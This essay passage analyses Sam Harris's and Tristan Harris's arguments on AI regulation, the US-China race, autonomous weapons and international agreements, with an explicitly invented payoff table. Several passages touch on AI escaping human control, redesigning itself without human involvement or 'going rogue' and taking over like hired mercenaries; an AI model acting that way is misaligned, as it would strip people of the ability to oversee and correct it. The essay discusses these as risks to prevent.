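Harris's public comments on regulation get no more specific than SB 1047. In the free half of the Suleyman episode, he said that since nobody could stop development, we would have to repair the rocket as it was taking off, but he didn't say what repairs the government should require. The episode's list of topics includes adding friction to the deployment of AI, but that discussion, too, is in the subscribers' half. He also isn't known to have endorsed a particular rule in episode 420, his June 2025 conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the work on the *AI 2027* scenario.

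In episode 469, Sam Harris asked his guest Tristan Harris what regulation he would create if he had a magic wand. Tristan Harris would make it a crime, punishable by jail, to let an AI repeatedly redesign itself without human involvement. He would also treat AI as a product, so that companies had a duty of care and were liable for foreseeable harms. Sam Harris didn't say whether he supported either idea. The first addresses his greatest fear, but the second has the same limits as liability under SB 1047.

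Later he asked whom a whistleblower at Anthropic or OpenAI could contact about worrying behavior in a model. Tristan Harris wasn't sure. Neither man mentioned California's new law, in force since January, which already protected the large developers' employees who took concerns about catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general.

### Top-down control and "Regulate me"

Sam Harris also asked in that episode whether there is "basically no regulation at this point". Tristan Harris agreed that there was almost none and named the Take It Down Act, a federal law on sexual deepfakes, as one of a few exceptions. Sam Harris had already said that no American regulation was "going to force anyone to do anything". Taken literally, this is wrong, because SB 53 forces large developers to publish their plans and report incidents. SB 53 doesn't contradict him if he meant that nothing forces them to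 slow down.

Sam Harris blamed part of this on the "dogma" that any control from above leads toward an "Orwellian infringement of freedom". He was replying to Tristan Harris, who had described Chinese rules that make AI companies switch off homework help during national exams and close social media apps to children at night. Sam Harris found the dogma understandable but "quite obviously dysfunctional", and then called it insane. Tristan Harris added that we regulate airplanes, drugs and sandwiches.

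China is a poor example for this argument, because Americans think of it when they worry about Orwellian control. But Harris is right that most regulation isn't like that. Andreessen's essay shows the attitude Harris was attacking. Andreessen wrote that a government would need totalitarian powers to stop AI from spreading, perhaps monitoring every computer and sending men in black helicopters to seize chips. That might be true of a ban on all AI, or of an attempt to retrieve an open model from everyone who had downloaded it. But enforcing SB 1047 would have taken auditors and lawyers, because few companies can afford the $100 million training runs it covered.

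Harris's other argument for regulation was that Sam Altman had asked for it. Harris said that for years Altman had answered questions about the danger with "Regulate me", meaning he couldn't solve the problem alone. Harris added, "I don't know if this is honest, maybe". Tristan Harris had heard the same from people inside the labs in 2023. When he took their request to Washington, officials told him they couldn't act until the public demanded it.

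Andreessen would see Altman as a "bootlegger", someone who supports regulation because he would profit from it, and the details of Altman's proposal give that view some support. In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of AI above a certain level of capability. Of the common proposals, licensing is the easiest for an established company to use against its competitors. Altman said the rules should spare smaller companies and open-source projects, but the agency would still decide who could compete with OpenAI at the frontier.

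OpenAI then opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that a patchwork of state laws would drive companies away. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Given this record, "Regulate me" is weak evidence that he would welcome strict rules. The record also fits poorly with the idea that he was determined to use licensing to keep competitors out, since he had come to oppose government approval.

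Harris cites Altman's request to show that a company in a race can't safely hold back by itself. The request need only be partly sincere to support this point, which could be true even if Altman also hoped to gain from the rules. But a chief executive's request doesn't show which rules a government should adopt. To answer Andreessen, Harris would have to say what the rules should require and whom they should cover, as Wiener did.

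## Competition with China and international agreement

A law can make American companies slow down together, but Chinese developers would be free to carry on. Harris takes this objection seriously and explained why in the Big Think interview.

### The case for winning

Harris thinks two races are already under way, one among Western companies and one between the West and any other society close to building powerful AI, most obviously China. He asked what a totalitarian society "not well disposed to our own" would do with "God-like power", and answered that we don't want to find out. He said China is "guaranteed" to try to build autonomous weapons and that, as with nuclear weapons, the game theory means America "can't opt out" of the danger. He concluded that "we need to win the arms race", but added that winning would leave most of the problems with AI unsolved.

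Harris's claim that we "can't" opt out is too strong, because a government could choose to stop. His argument depends on his other claim, that opting out would be bad for us, which relies on a moral judgment about the two sides. He said they don't have an equal claim to the moral high ground, and that some futures are wrong to want even if billions of people want them.

But Harris also distrusts the Americans who would win the race. In episode 450 of *Making Sense* he called the American government "kleptocratic", and he has a low opinion of most of the AI executives. He could reply that Americans, unlike the Chinese, can vote out bad leaders. His own worries about AI weaken that reply, since a government that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to listen to them.

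Andreessen made a simpler argument about China in his 2023 essay. He wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that China will dominate it, because the Chinese government sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that approach abroad. He borrowed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy: "We win, they lose." Andreessen doesn't believe AI can escape human control, so for him racing has no great downside and winning would solve the problem. Harris agrees that China must not win, but he thinks the AI could destroy whoever wins the race. That is why he told Big Think that the real solution is a world with enough political sanity and cooperation to end the race.

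### Autonomous weapons

Harris has changed his mind about weapons that attack without a human decision, mainly because he believes China will build them and America needs something to counter them. He used to consider them "almost definitionally a bad thing". He told Big Think he now finds it conceivable that they would judge better than people when to use lethal force. They would make mistakes, but perhaps fewer than we would by "keeping a monkey in the loop". He expects people to accept self-driving cars for the same reason, and eventually to think it unethical to drive.

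The comparison with cars leaves out the enemy, who will try to make a weapon fire at the wrong target. A soldier can also refuse an order to shoot at a crowd. Deterrence is the stronger argument, because it requires only that an army without these weapons would lose to one with them. But Harris was talking about weaponizing "the most powerful AI", and he fears those systems may stop caring what we want.

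Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, also considers bans unlikely. He told the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez that "circuit breakers" are vital, and he is deeply concerned about automating the command of nuclear weapons. A country could act on Harris's view of deterrence and still accept such limits.

### How much a lead is worth

The fear of losing to China is greatest if even a small lead would be decisive. According to the Future of Life Institute, Harris said in his 2016 talk that a six-month lead would be like being 500,000 years ahead (half a year multiplied by his factor of a million). In episode 469, he supposed that a two-month lead might be enough "to basically win the world".

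In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticizes Dario Amodei but agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. He asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why we should assume that America would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

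Scharre denies that there is an arms race in military spending. AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget, and he thinks the real competition is over whose organizations can adopt the technology. The budget figure is weak evidence against Harris, because private companies pay for the frontier models he worries about. The point about adoption is a stronger objection, because if an army needs years to learn to use a new system, a rival has time to catch up with a laboratory that is two months ahead.

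Whether a small lead is decisive also affects how carefully America can proceed. If a two-month lead would be decisive, the leading country can't spend two months on extra safety tests without risking defeat. Otherwise, America could slow down somewhat without giving China global dominance.

A decisive lead would also be dangerous to hold. In episode 450 Harris imagined that China had built a perfectly obedient AI that could cancel all of America's efforts. He gave a 50-50 chance that America would "just bomb them", and he thought China might use nuclear weapons if America built one first. Harris meant this to show how far the world is from being able to cooperate. It is also an objection to his own advice, because if China reasoned this way, it might attack before America could use its lead.

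### How to be slow and careful

In episode 469, Sam Harris told Tristan Harris that people can't break free of the logic of the arms race, and that "we just cannot lose to China", according to the transcript from The Singju Post. He then asked, "How do we become slow and careful under those conditions?"

Tristan Harris answered by asking how likely America was to control the superintelligence that was supposed to make it dominant. Sam Harris recalled that Tristan Harris had previously pointed out that America was first with social media, and asked, "What exactly did we win?"

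Tristan Harris thought the real competition was over who could govern a technology well. He said that America had invented a "psychological bazooka" and fired it at its own brain. He also retold the historian Yuval Noah Harari's story of the Britons who hired Saxon mercenaries to fight the Scots and Picts after the Romans left. The Saxons were strong enough to fight them off, and then they took over. Tristan Harris said that between the United States and China, "AI will win". The story reminded Sam Harris of men with bunkers who have hired Navy SEALs to guard them at the end of the world and expect to keep control of the SEALs.

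The two men assumed different outcomes. Sam Harris had asked about a superintelligence aligned enough with its makers to give them real power, and Tristan Harris replied that the makers weren't on track to control it. Since nobody knows which will happen, America has reason to fear both coming second and coming first. Tristan Harris's reply makes winning look less attractive, but it doesn't explain how to slow down if China won't.

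### An illustration with invented payoffs

Suppose two countries must each choose between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | No risk of catastrophe | 20% risk if anyone races |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2 each | 2 each |
| One races alone | 10 for the racer, −10 for the other | −12 for the racer, −28 for the other |
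| Both race | 0 each | −20 each |

If there is no risk of catastrophe, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing earns it 10 instead of 2 if the other shows restraint, and 0 instead of −10 if the other races. So both race and get 0, although each would get 2 if both showed restraint. This roughly matches Andreessen's view that the technology itself poses no danger.

The last column adds a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both countries with −100. A lone racer now has an 80 percent chance of 10 and a 20 percent chance of −100, for an average of −12. If the other country restrains, restraining is now better, because it gives 2 rather than −12. But if the other country races, racing is still better, because it gives −20 rather than −28.

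Sam Harris can therefore say, without contradicting himself, that America shouldn't opt out alone and that it should seek an agreement. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an October interview, Tristan Harris said that the race changes once the fear of everyone losing outweighs the fear of losing to a rival. With these payoffs, once the risk exceeds about 7 percent, each side does best to hold back if the other does.

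An agreement still has to be believable. At a 20 percent risk, a country does better by holding back only if it thinks there is more than about a 36 percent chance that its rival is holding back too. A promise does little to raise that confidence, because a country planning to race would make the same promise. Inspections can raise it, and they can be worthwhile even if they are imperfect.

The result also depends on what the people in charge believe. Tristan Harris said in episode 469 that some AI leaders have subconsciously accepted the end of the world, and would at least like it to have their logo on it. Sam Harris agreed. Suppose a leader thinks the 20 percent risk will remain even if both countries restrain. To that leader, mutual restraint looks worth −18.4 and racing alone still −12, so racing is once again the better choice. To prefer restraint, such people have to believe that it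 would make AI less dangerous, not just that AI is dangerous.

The example also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that a lone racer, with nobody to beat, is more careful and runs only a 10 percent risk. A country that holds back while the other races then gets −19, slightly better than the −20 it would get by joining in. In that case America should opt out even if China doesn't. Harris's advice against opting out therefore assumes that America's withdrawal wouldn't reduce the danger by much. He hasn't defended that assumption, and it is in some tension with his complaint that the race makes everyone reckless.

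### The alliance and the "stop button"

Harris outlined a route to an agreement in episode 450, after his interviewer asked whether he wouldn't want Sam Altman or the United States to get there first. He wanted an American president who could unite the world's democracies, including the European allies, Canada and Australia, on China and AI as well as on Russia's war in Ukraine. Together, he said, they could credibly threaten China "with a plunge back into poverty" by taking back their supply chains. They should also offer a "carrot", the chance to solve global problems jointly. He said the democracies needed this leverage because "we need to be able to hit the stop button somehow".

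He didn't explain what the button would stop. Since he had just said he wasn't talking about stopping AI development, he probably meant the power to halt a dangerous project, which the democracies might never have to use.

Carrying out the threat would be expensive for both sides. China sells a great deal to the democracies, but it also refines most of the world's rare earths, which the democracies need for electronics and weapons. A threat of poverty might also make China more eager for an AI that would free it from such threats. To know when to carry out the threat, the democracies would have to verify what China was doing, and a training run is harder to detect than a missile test. The nearest precedent is from 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands joined American restrictions on selling China advanced chipmaking machines. Those restrictions made AI development harder for China, but they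 didn't produce an agreement to slow down.

The plan also pressures only China. An agreement would have to bind American companies too, and Harris complains that almost nothing restrains them now.

He thought the plan was out of reach anyway, and he attributed this "to an extraordinary degree", though not exclusively, to Donald Trump. He argued that under "America first" the country had come to treat its allies as contemptible and was more comfortable making deals with governments, such as those of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, that don't hold themselves to any standard of decency. He didn't think Kamala Harris had been a good candidate, but he was sure that under her the country would still be trying to solve global problems sanely. He also doubted that the public was ready, because so many people relied on Joe Rogan and Tucker Carlson to explain the world to them.

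### A disaster or a summit

Harris thinks that if no president will build the alliance, it may take the Chernobyl-scale disaster he spoke of in episode 469 to bring "China and America to the table with ashen faces".

Tristan Harris had mentioned Chernobyl first, as a disaster to avoid, and he wasn't convinced that anyone could still steer afterward. He hoped that fear could prompt action before such a disaster. His example was *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that depressed Reagan. Tristan Harris said its director later received a White House note crediting the film with helping to make Reagan's Reykjavik meeting with Mikhail Gorbachev possible.

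An AI disaster would have to be bad enough to frighten the US and Chinese governments into an agreement but small enough to survive, and nobody can ensure that. The governments might also blame each other. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 led to a treaty within months, but that treaty required countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect them, and it didn't stop anyone from building reactors.

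Tristan Harris also gave examples of rivals cooperating without a disaster to prompt them. India and Pakistan shared the waters of the Indus under a treaty for more than 60 years, and the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on smallpox vaccination. Sam Harris agreed that even enemies ought to be able to make an exception, a "carve out for the end of the world". The Indus treaty is less encouraging than it sounds, because India suspended it in 2025 and river water is easier to measure than progress in AI.

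A closer example is the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is hard to verify, but neither country has much reason to break it. An agreement to slow AI development would be different, because each country would give up something it wants.

Tristan Harris's most modest proposal was a "red line phone" for the two countries to share evidence of AI going rogue. He thought AI had little chance of getting onto the agenda when Trump and Xi met in May 2026. But after their summit that September, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to The News International's *US, China agree on AI ‘communication channel’ after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the governments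 also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November.

Harris isn't known to have commented on the Trump-Xi summit. The summit counts somewhat against his pessimism, because Trump agreed to the talks without a Chernobyl-like disaster or a united front of democracies. But analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) expected the competition to continue. A channel for reporting accidents doesn't limit what either country builds or let either inspect the other's laboratories.
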